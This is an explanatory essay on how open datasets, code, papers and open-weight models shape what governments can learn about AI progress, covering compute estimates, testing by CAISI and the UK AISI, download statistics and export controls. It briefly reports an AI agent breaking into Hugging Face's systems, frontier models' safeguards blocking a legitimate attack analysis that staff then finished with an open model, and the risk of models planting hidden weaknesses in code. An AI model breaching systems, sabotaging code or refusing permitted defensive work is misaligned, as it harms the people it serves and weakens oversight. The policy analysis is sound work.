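# How widely shared open AI tools affect what governments can see of AI progress

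## What governments monitor and what open AI tools are

Open AI tools are datasets, software frameworks, published algorithms and model weights that anyone may obtain and use to build artificial intelligence (AI). University groups, start-ups and the largest companies all use them. Government analysts also treat public papers and downloadable models as evidence of how far the technology has come and which developers have reached that point. But the same tools let developers unknown to officials build capable AI. Whether wide sharing leaves a government better or worse informed depends on what developers share and what the government wants to know.

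### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. Frontier models are among the most capable in existence, released or not, and building one requires data, algorithms, computing power and skilled staff. The data are mostly text, code and images. The algorithms cover the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips, and a large project uses tens of thousands of them. Skilled staff are needed because much of the knowledge about how to keep a big training run from failing is never published.

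Compute is the easiest of these to count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations in a training run. For language models a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, and about four more when the training procedure works backward to find how each parameter should change. (Where a model switches on only part of its network for each token, *N* counts only the active part.) Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can do this sum, because Meta published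 both numbers. Some laws now contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and acquires most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on feedback about its answers, for example to make it follow instructions or write better code. Inference is running the trained model, with its weights fixed. It takes only about 2*N* FLOP per token, but a popular service processes a great many tokens.

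An observer would be much more likely to notice the pretraining of a frontier model than a modest fine-tuning job. Pretraining occupies a large stock of chips for weeks or months, while a modest fine-tuning job may need only a few rented machines and can still produce a serious commercial product. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that Cursor, which makes coding software, built its own model on top of a Chinese one that it could download.

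### Four kinds of open tool, and how open they are

Common Crawl is a well-known open dataset of billions of web pages, run by a non-profit, and developers have trained many language models on it. PyTorch, which began at Facebook, is a software framework that handles the calculus of training and communication with the chips, so a researcher can define a network in a few dozen lines of code. The transformer is a published algorithm. Google researchers described this network design in a 2017 paper, and most large language models still use it in some form. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters.

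These tools save their users very different amounts of work. PyTorch saves a developer some programming. A better algorithm from a paper can lower the compute bill, but a developer who uses it still has to pay the rest. Someone who downloads weights pays nothing for pretraining, because the original developer has already done it.

AI tools also differ in how open they are. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send requests to the model on the company's machines, and in some cases fine-tune it, but not download its weights. Meta let people download Llama's weights, but its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and it did not release the training data. DeepSeek also withheld the training data for its R1 model, but released the model under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.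 The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, shares the most, publishing the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with snapshots from partway through training. People call all of these except GPT-4 "open source", which obscures the differences between them. A government laboratory that has only the weights can test a model extensively but may not be able to work out what went into it. If the developer also publishes the training data and code, the laboratory can check the developer's account by repeating parts of the work.

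### A proposal from 2021 and its limits

The case for governments to monitor AI systematically is fairly recent. Whittlestone and Clark made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), when one of them worked at a Cambridge research centre and the other at Anthropic, an AI developer. They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information because they gathered it by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow for a technology that kept surprising them. Clearview AI's facial recognition and deepfake video had both spread before officials had any good way to scrutinise them. Nobody in government kept figures on AI comparable to the regular inflation figures that finance ministries use to run an economy.

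Whittlestone and Clark thought the field could be followed without much difficulty. Researchers already compared their systems on public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and posted most of their papers online for free. They had also begun to publish "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, data and compute. But governments had no one to collect all this information. Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually.

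*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposes that governments measure two broad things. The first is the behaviour of systems already on the market. The paper's model is a 2019 exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but the paper calls for a continuous stream of such results instead of an occasional audit. The second is the progress of research: which subfields attract the most papers, how fast benchmark scores rise, and how much data and compute the leading experiments use. The paper includes data and compute because they can give warning before performance does. With language models, it argues, a government that knows where large amounts of compute are in use has an early idea of who is likely to deploy a highly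 capable system.

They wanted governments to set the objectives for measurement and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes, while universities and contractors did part of the work. They recommended starting with small pilot projects for a named policy customer. They feared that a measurement body would produce information but have no connection to the people who make decisions.

In a footnote that has aged badly, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could see. This was a sensible restraint in 2021 and probably made the proposal easier to accept, but it also meant that the scheme could be only as good as what developers chose to publish or sell.

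Within two years the leading developers were publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) used this as an example of what happens when a government depends on others for its information. The institute, a British research body set up by the Nuffield Foundation, reviewed the existing trackers of AI progress and found shortcomings in each. The best source on inputs was a database of more than 500 models from the research group Epoch. Its staff relied on developers' publications and estimated the rest, so the database would miss unreleased models and always be retrospective. The European Commission's AI Watch project ran dashboards that did not use live data, and the main database of AI accidents depended on news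 stories and volunteers.

In Britain nobody systematically reported how much compute developers used for training and deployment, or the size and origin of their training data. The government, unlike private trackers, could compel disclosure. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that it require standard documentation from developers, have cloud companies help collect it, and if necessary impose a legal duty to disclose on systems above some level of risk. As first steps, the institute proposed a national register of AI harms, regular statistics on compute (drawn partly from customs and export-control records) and a request that developers give notice of large training runs. These measures would have gone well beyond the customer's view of 2021, but they would have covered only the UK, and the institute acknowledged that many frontier capabilities were emerging elsewhere.

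### Who does this work now

Governments have since built much of what they lacked when the two documents were written. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in late 2023. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, but no direct regulatory powers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models and can legally demand documents from them.

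The American counterpart, part of NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An executive order has renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal government, and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects at NASA. The new abbreviation appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice from late November, but the centre's agreements and model tests from earlier in the year used the name CAISI.

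CAISI has the privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark disclaimed, but only when developers agree to it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The centre can test open-weight models without an agreement, but it needs somewhere to run them. In early 2026, Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that it was looking for companies that could get newly released open-weight models working quickly.

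CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show why a government might want its own measurements. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with current American ones. CAISI put it about eight months behind, nearer to the older GPT-5, and concluded that the gap between the two countries was growing. The Decoder pointed out that an independent index shows the gap holding fairly steady, so official measurements can still be disputed. Officials also can't rely much on testing by others. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one followed all four of the practices it recommends, while most followed none.

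The tests have changed too. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that a model can score well on a public benchmark because the answers were in its training data. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre, avoids this by staying private. FedScoop reported that about 30 frontier models have been tested on it, with a typical accuracy of 50% and a best of roughly 67%. In July, NIST also launched a wider testing programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

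In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the centre had little influence on that summer's decisions about whether Anthropic and OpenAI could release new models, according to Transformer. This looks a lot like the disconnected measurement body described in the 2021 warning. Despite the halt, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It includes Kimi K3's results on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

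Some of the work has moved to intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not provide for public results, an omission Hickok (2026) criticized in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers give the government access to a model that meets the threshold for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it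 prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which presumably matters to AISI in London.

### Four questions about visibility

Visibility, for a government, means the answers it can get to four questions:

1. Who is developing the system?
2. With what inputs (data, algorithms, compute, staff)?
3. To what level of ability?
4. How long does it take before the government knows?

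A government can have good information on one of these and little on another. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, American officials knew the developer's name and could measure the model's ability themselves. But they could not learn from testing the weights what DeepSeek had spent to produce them, and they got the weights only when everyone else did. With a frontier model inside an American company, officials may know roughly how many chips the company owns but not what the model can do.

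The fourth question is the easiest to get wrong, because people count from a model's release when they should count from when the ability first exists. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and gives it to its first outside partners in June. An official who gets access 30 days before the partners is early relative to the release, but still sees the model about four months after it was finished. If the developer never releases the model, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days. How much the delay matters depends on what the model can do in the meantime. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments need to know before anyone builds a system capable of automating AI research. It warns that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model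 before officials knew it existed.

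## Why sharing can widen or narrow a government's view

A developer can be open about what its AI systems can do, or about the science and source code that help others build such systems. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that these two kinds of openness affect governments in nearly opposite ways. Openness about capabilities makes it easier for officials to see when and where they would have to step in to keep control of advanced AI, while sharing science and code spreads development among more organisations in more countries, which leaves officials with more places to look.

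### Abilities and methods

Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make governments more likely to nationalise the leading AI projects, and openness about science and code to make them less likely to, because a project that has published everything has little left to seize. He added that an open research culture might make researchers more hostile to state control. Governments with milder plans, such as testing new models or warning hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, also need to know where the capable systems are.

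A company could show officials an unreleased model's test results while keeping the training method secret, or publish the method without revealing how good its best model is. Bostrom thought that foresight depends more on knowing a project's capabilities, goals and plans than on knowing its technical details and code. By this reasoning, honest test results on an unreleased model would probably be more useful to an official than its training code.

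Bostrom mentions in a note that openness about capabilities has a drawback. In one simple model, developers who can see how far their rivals have come race harder and take less care, even when they learn nothing that helps them build AI. Because this risk comes from competitors watching each other, a company could avoid much of it by showing its results only to a government. CAISI's private tests of unreleased American models work roughly this way.

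Open-weight models don't fit neatly into this scheme. Bostrom's list of things to be open about includes source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but not trained weights, which few people discussed separately in 2017. Releasing weights is a form of openness about capabilities, since any government laboratory can then measure what the model does, but it also gives those capabilities away.

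CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed the effects of open models on oversight after a White House executive order of October 2023 asked for advice on the subject. In favour of openness, it noted that developers post their models on a few big platforms, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where observers can see who released what and when new fine-tuned versions appear. A handful of companies also make most of the popular base models, so officials can concentrate on them. Against openness, CSET noted that people can fine-tune a model in private and post nothing, and that fine-tuned versions often get less testing than the originals. Also, if the maker of a base model hides its training data, nobody can fully account for the models that others build on it.

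A government can learn a good deal about the company that released an open-weight model but very little about the people who run the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an AI agent, later traced to OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then finished the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Hugging Face had not disclosed this, neither Z.ai nor any government could easily have found out.

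### Equal algorithms and unequal compute

Bostrom also argued, more encouragingly for governments, that sharing would favour existing powers. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, differences in performance come mainly from compute and data. Computing power is spread fairly widely around the world, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. In a closed field, an algorithmic breakthrough is a matter of luck and may happen in a single place. A company or small group is more likely to have such a breakthrough to itself than to own most of the world's computers.

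Open algorithms make a count of chips more informative. A laboratory can use a secret method without any outward sign, whereas tens of thousands of chips need a building and a power supply. Suppose one company has twice as many chips as another, but the smaller company has a secret method that makes each of its chips do the work of three. An official who ranked the two by hardware would get the order wrong. If the smaller company published its method, the larger one could adopt it, and the ranking by hardware would soon be right again.

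But published algorithms also help small groups, as Bostrom recognised. In a perfectly closed field, every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, which gives large organisations a big advantage, whereas in an open field a small group can build on the shared ideas by adding one of its own. He was particularly concerned about a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has more computing power than the right algorithm would need. The last missing idea would then be enough for a sudden jump in ability, and it might come from anywhere. Whether openness helps or hurts established powers therefore depends on whether hardware or software is limiting AI progress, and Bostrom said in 2017 that nobody knew which it would be.

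Hardware still constrains anyone who trains a frontier model from scratch, although better shared algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for any given ability. Someone who downloads the weights needs far less. *The Closing Window* says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster of a few chips to run. Bostrom's argument about compute assumes that people share only ideas and code. Once weights are shared too, counting chips can help a government find the organisations that train large models, but not those that only have a copy.

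### A model of idea discovery

Bostrom supported his point about small groups with a short piece of mathematics, which he called "too simple to be realistic". Suppose that building some AI system takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes upon any particular idea at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. The chance that a lone researcher has still not found a given idea after *y* years is $e^{-ry}$, so the chance of having found it is

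$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}$$

A group of *n* researchers who tell each other everything finds ideas *n* times as fast. Its chance of having a given idea after *y* years is

$$q = 1 - e^{-rny}$$

Success takes all *k* ideas. The lone researcher therefore succeeds with probability $p^k$ and the group with probability $q^k$, and the group's advantage is

$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^k$$

Since *q* is larger than *p*, this ratio grows with every additional idea that is needed.

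Bostrom gave no numbers, so the values here are illustrative. If *r* is 0.01, a researcher would take a hundred years on average to find a particular idea. For a period of ten years and a group of 20, *p* is then about 0.095 and *q* about 0.865. The last column below gives the chance that at least one of 20 people succeeds if they work separately and share nothing.

| Ideas still missing | One researcher | Group of 20 | Group's advantage | Any of 20 working separately |
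|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09% | 65% | about 750 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 75% | about 83 | 17% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 86% | about 9 | 86% |

If three ideas are missing and other people publish two of them, the group's chance rises from 65% to 86%. The lone researcher's chance rises about 110-fold, from less than one in a thousand to almost one in ten.

The last column matters most here because a government mostly wants to know whether anyone outside the places it watches will succeed. With three ideas missing, 20 separate researchers have a 1.7% chance that at least one of them succeeds, so an official who watches only the big laboratory is watching nearly all of the risk. With one idea missing, the 20 separate researchers are exactly as likely as the laboratory to produce a success, because pooling discoveries doesn't help when there is only one to make. (In symbols, $1-(1-p)^n$ equals *q*.) There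 are also many more than 20 AI researchers outside any one laboratory.

The government can also read the papers that help the outsiders. If its analysts do, they can tell that fewer ideas are missing than before and that small groups are therefore more worth watching, but they can't tell from the papers which ones to watch.

The figure of 750 should not be taken literally. It depends heavily on the period chosen. With three ideas missing, the group's advantage is about 6,000 over one year and about 16 over fifty. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing until someone has found the last one. Real discoveries are not independent, since one often suggests the next, and some researchers are far better than others. The model also treats a published idea as fully available to everyone, but outsiders still lack the unpublished know-how of large training runs, so publication helps them less than the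 table implies. The model counts people, but a small firm with many AI research agents may now behave more like a large group.

The most serious omission is compute. A lone researcher who finds the last idea still has to train something with it. Suppose that only one such researcher in a thousand could get the necessary chips, while the group certainly could. The group's advantage with one idea missing would then be about 9,000 instead of 9, and the official could go back to watching large laboratories. Open weights partly reverse this, because a researcher whose idea improves an existing AI model can download that model instead of training one from scratch. The calculation therefore supports the fairly limited conclusion that published ideas make small groups matter more where the remaining work needs little compute, and change much less where it still takes a large data centre.

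### The dispute over limiting open releases

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, wanted more scrutiny of open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that this scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

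The debate over open weights is mostly about safety, competition and China, and the two sides agree more about visibility than they appear to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access or prevent misuse. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open weights but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The two sides disagree about whether limits on release would leave anyone better informed.

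The case for limits rests largely on the fact that nobody can take back a release. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments without the option of restraining AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model both get the worst rating, "Almost Impossible". The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and thousands of people may download them. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. Even when a model has never left its developer, verifying that it has been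 deleted is an unsolved problem.

A public release is about the most visible thing a developer can do, so officials can hardly miss it, but they lose any prospect of knowing where the copies are. Barnett's plan for restraint relies on watching training, which takes large clusters. After the release of a dangerous model, a government would also have to watch inference on small clusters, and he doubts that it could. His worst rating for releases applies only to catastrophically dangerous models, and he does not count existing systems among them, so the rating is no reason to think that today's open-weight releases have already closed off a government's view of the frontier.

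Barnett also expects that a government serious about restraint would have to limit some research, ideally only work that raises general AI capabilities. To check compliance, it could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. The interviews would give officials new information, but the limits would take away the published research from which they now learn about new methods. Interviews would be a good replacement in countries that cooperated. Officials would know less than they do today about researchers who moved to a country that didn't, because those researchers would neither publish nor answer questions.

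**Outside scrutiny.** *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the opposite case. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. With access to the model itself, auditors and regulators can look for concealed failures, such as planting hidden weaknesses in the code it writes. Customers of a closed model have to take the developer's word for much of this. The commentary acknowledges that the original developer of an open model has limited visibility of how people use it, while closed developers can watch for malicious use and suspend accounts.

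How much scrutiny a government gains in this way depends on how good the open models are. The commentary criticizes companies for releasing the weights of models behind the frontier while keeping their best models closed. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before GPT-5, a stronger closed model. So a regulator who examines the best open model is usually studying abilities that closed models had some months earlier. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AISI put the best open Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Open models therefore give governments a useful and fairly recent view of AI progress, but reveal little about what companies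 keep in-house.

Open models also make it possible to count derived models publicly, but these counts can look more exact than they are. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that developers had derived 160,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. A year later, the Manhattan Institute put the number at 151,448. The true number has surely not fallen, so the two must have counted differently. Neither figure includes versions that people made but never uploaded.

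Another argument against limits is that they don't work. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to the model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street concludes that a company can restrict a model but not a capability. However, the firms had an easier task than Mythos did, because they knew from Anthropic's announcement which software had flaws to find.

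R Street is reassured that independent researchers reproduced the results and published them. I think the publication matters more than the reproduction as evidence of what governments can see. Vidoc and Aisle chose to tell everyone, which is how officials learned that old open models could produce these results. A criminal group could have done the same work and kept quiet. Anthropic, by contrast, had a list of everyone with access to Mythos. If R Street is right about diffusion, the government could tell from that list who had the model, but the list was a poor guide to who had the ability, and officials who relied on it would have been too confident.

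Several proposals would keep open releases but have someone examine the models first. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and record why they decided to release. It argues that an early "heads up" would make officials less likely to overreact later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and would let developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can contain its risks.

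The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies an antitrust safe harbour they want, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security threats without being accused of collusion. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A government would then know roughly when the next American open model was coming, and an evaluator would have examined it before release. The safe harbour might also help companies detect one of those threats, distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Chinese companies have used fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. Each American company sees only the accounts on its own service, but companies that pooled their records could recognise a campaign that spans several services. However, the scheme would not cover Chinese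 developers, and the American companies would presumably hold back their strongest models, so the evaluations would reveal little about the frontier.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US administration, by contrast, exempts open-weight models from US companies from its voluntary review of new frontier models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this is no reason to excuse them from risk requirements. On visibility alone, that argument seems right. Officials can still ask the developer of a closed model for changes after release, but with an open model they have only the time before release to learn something they can act on.

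On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Even with full control of a closed model, the developer did not know which users the order covered. The order was an unpublished letter, and the National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

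No such letter could switch off an open-weight model. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access. The checks would produce a list of downloaders, which would improve visibility until someone on the list passed the file on. Another article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad controls could push activity into other countries and "reduce visibility into where models are actually going". Chips are harder to copy than files. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's newest controls, which apply to chips and to the data centres that rent them out.

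Washington does not decide what Chinese companies release. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this to mean that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. In October China proposed export controls on AI, and Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, took this to mean that Beijing can stop the outflow but is not doing so now. If it did, fewer people abroad could use Chinese models without anyone's knowledge, but American officials would also lose their best evidence about Chinese AI. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines it chose. To test a closed Chinese model, it would have to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or leave the work to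 the intelligence agencies.

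## What public models, code and papers reveal

Officials can examine the models, papers and code that AI developers make public, and look up how often people download each model, without legal powers or anyone's permission. How much a government learns from this material varies a lot, because most of it exists to help researchers and programmers find each other's work, and only the model weights let officials measure a model's abilities directly.

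### Papers and code

Researchers published about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The survey's staff used an automatic classifier to find the AI papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Because the catalogue lists authors, institutions and citations, an analyst can see which subjects are growing and where the people working on them are based. Chinese institutions now lead in both papers and citations, and had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

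A government can read a new paper on the day its authors post it, but statistics on papers take much longer. The 2026 edition of those statistics stops at 2024, partly because papers need time to collect citations. Authors also choose what to post, so if a company's researchers stop writing about a method, an analyst can't tell whether they abandoned it or found that it works well enough to keep secret. Universities write many of the papers but now build very few of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Epoch AI's database, companies alone built 87 and universities alone built one.

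Counts of public code are similarly hard to interpret. GitHub, the best-known site for sharing code, held about 5.58 million AI projects in 2025, but most are personal experiments that nobody else looks at. Stanford HAI counted 206,880 projects that at least ten users had marked with a star, less than 4% of the total. American developers had 31.7% of these, Europeans 24.5% and Chinese developers 11%. The survey probably understates the Chinese share because it leaves out domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, which many programmers in China use. The location of GitHub users is also uncertain, because so many people in China and Hong Kong hide their internet address that the survey now relies on the location they enter in their profiles.

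A code repository keeps a dated record of each change, so officials can follow how quickly a published method becomes working software, usually within days of programmers uploading it. But they can't find the code that trains the strongest models there. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 released no training code, and only four models had fully open-source training code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* welcomes the growth in public projects but cautions that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness.

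### Downloads and family trees

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows each model's downloads over the past 30 days. An official who wants a longer history has to save the figures regularly or get them from the company. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. To remove automatic traffic, they counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads. For some comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. The logs covered only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so deleted models are missing.

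Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%, and international or online groups another 23.8%. Longpre and colleagues identified countries only for organisations, to protect individuals' privacy, so more than half of the downloads have no country attached. Many of these went to groups that repackage big companies' models to run on cheaper hardware. The national ranking can change depending on whether an analyst credits such downloads to the repackager or to the original developer.

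*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower set of about 1,500 leading open language models and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and the American ones 723 million. These totals include every request for a model file, so they are not comparable with those from the internal logs, but China was ahead by August 2025 in both studies.

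Neither study measures use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers counts as one download, while a programmer's automated test may download the same small model every night. The counts also miss people who use cloud companies' own copies or get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models from six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

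Lambert and Brand still think the broad trends are right because other data agree. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues trusted OpenRouter's data less because its range of models and customers is limited. An unusual customer base alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but 70% is not a reliable estimate of China's share of open-model use worldwide.

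CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has used download counts as evidence of adoption. It concluded that few people had adopted Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, because after a month the model had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. But Moonshot's K2 models have about a trillion parameters, so hardly anyone can run one at home, whereas the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop. A few hosting companies could serve K2 to many customers after downloading it once each. Lambert and Brand partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's downloads with those of models of similar size.

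In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue that officials who watch only frontier training runs will miss where people adopt AI. That is a good reason to collect download data, but officials can't use it as a warning system for new abilities, since nobody can download a model before its release.

Hugging Face also keeps a partial record of which model came from which. Someone who uploads a modified model can name the original in a field called "base_model", which lets researchers trace how models are related. Lambert and Brand did this for derived models with more than five downloads, excluding those that only change the file format. Among new models in this set, the share based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A wave of spam in June 2024 still got through the filter. Differences in filtering rules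 may well explain why published counts of models derived from Qwen disagree.

Uploaders fill in the field that names a model's parent, and many leave it blank or get it wrong. For the 2,875 models that mattered most in their data, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to trace the parentage by hand. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so an analyst who has both files can often recognise the parent without the field, but a closed product offers no file to compare. Fortune (2026) named Kimi as the Chinese model that helped Cursor build its coding agent, and reported that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. A model trained on another's outputs need not contain any of its weights, so Inkling might show no sign of Kimi even under close inspection. The delivery company DoorDash gives some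 of its routine work to Kimi K2.6, which the public knows because DoorDash's chief technology officer mentioned it on social media.

### Weights that governments can test

A government can test a model itself if the model's weights are published. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the results. It then ran its own tests, some of which used questions that no developer had seen.

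Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, mainly because of PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The table shows percentage scores on PortBench and two public tests, GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software).

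| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

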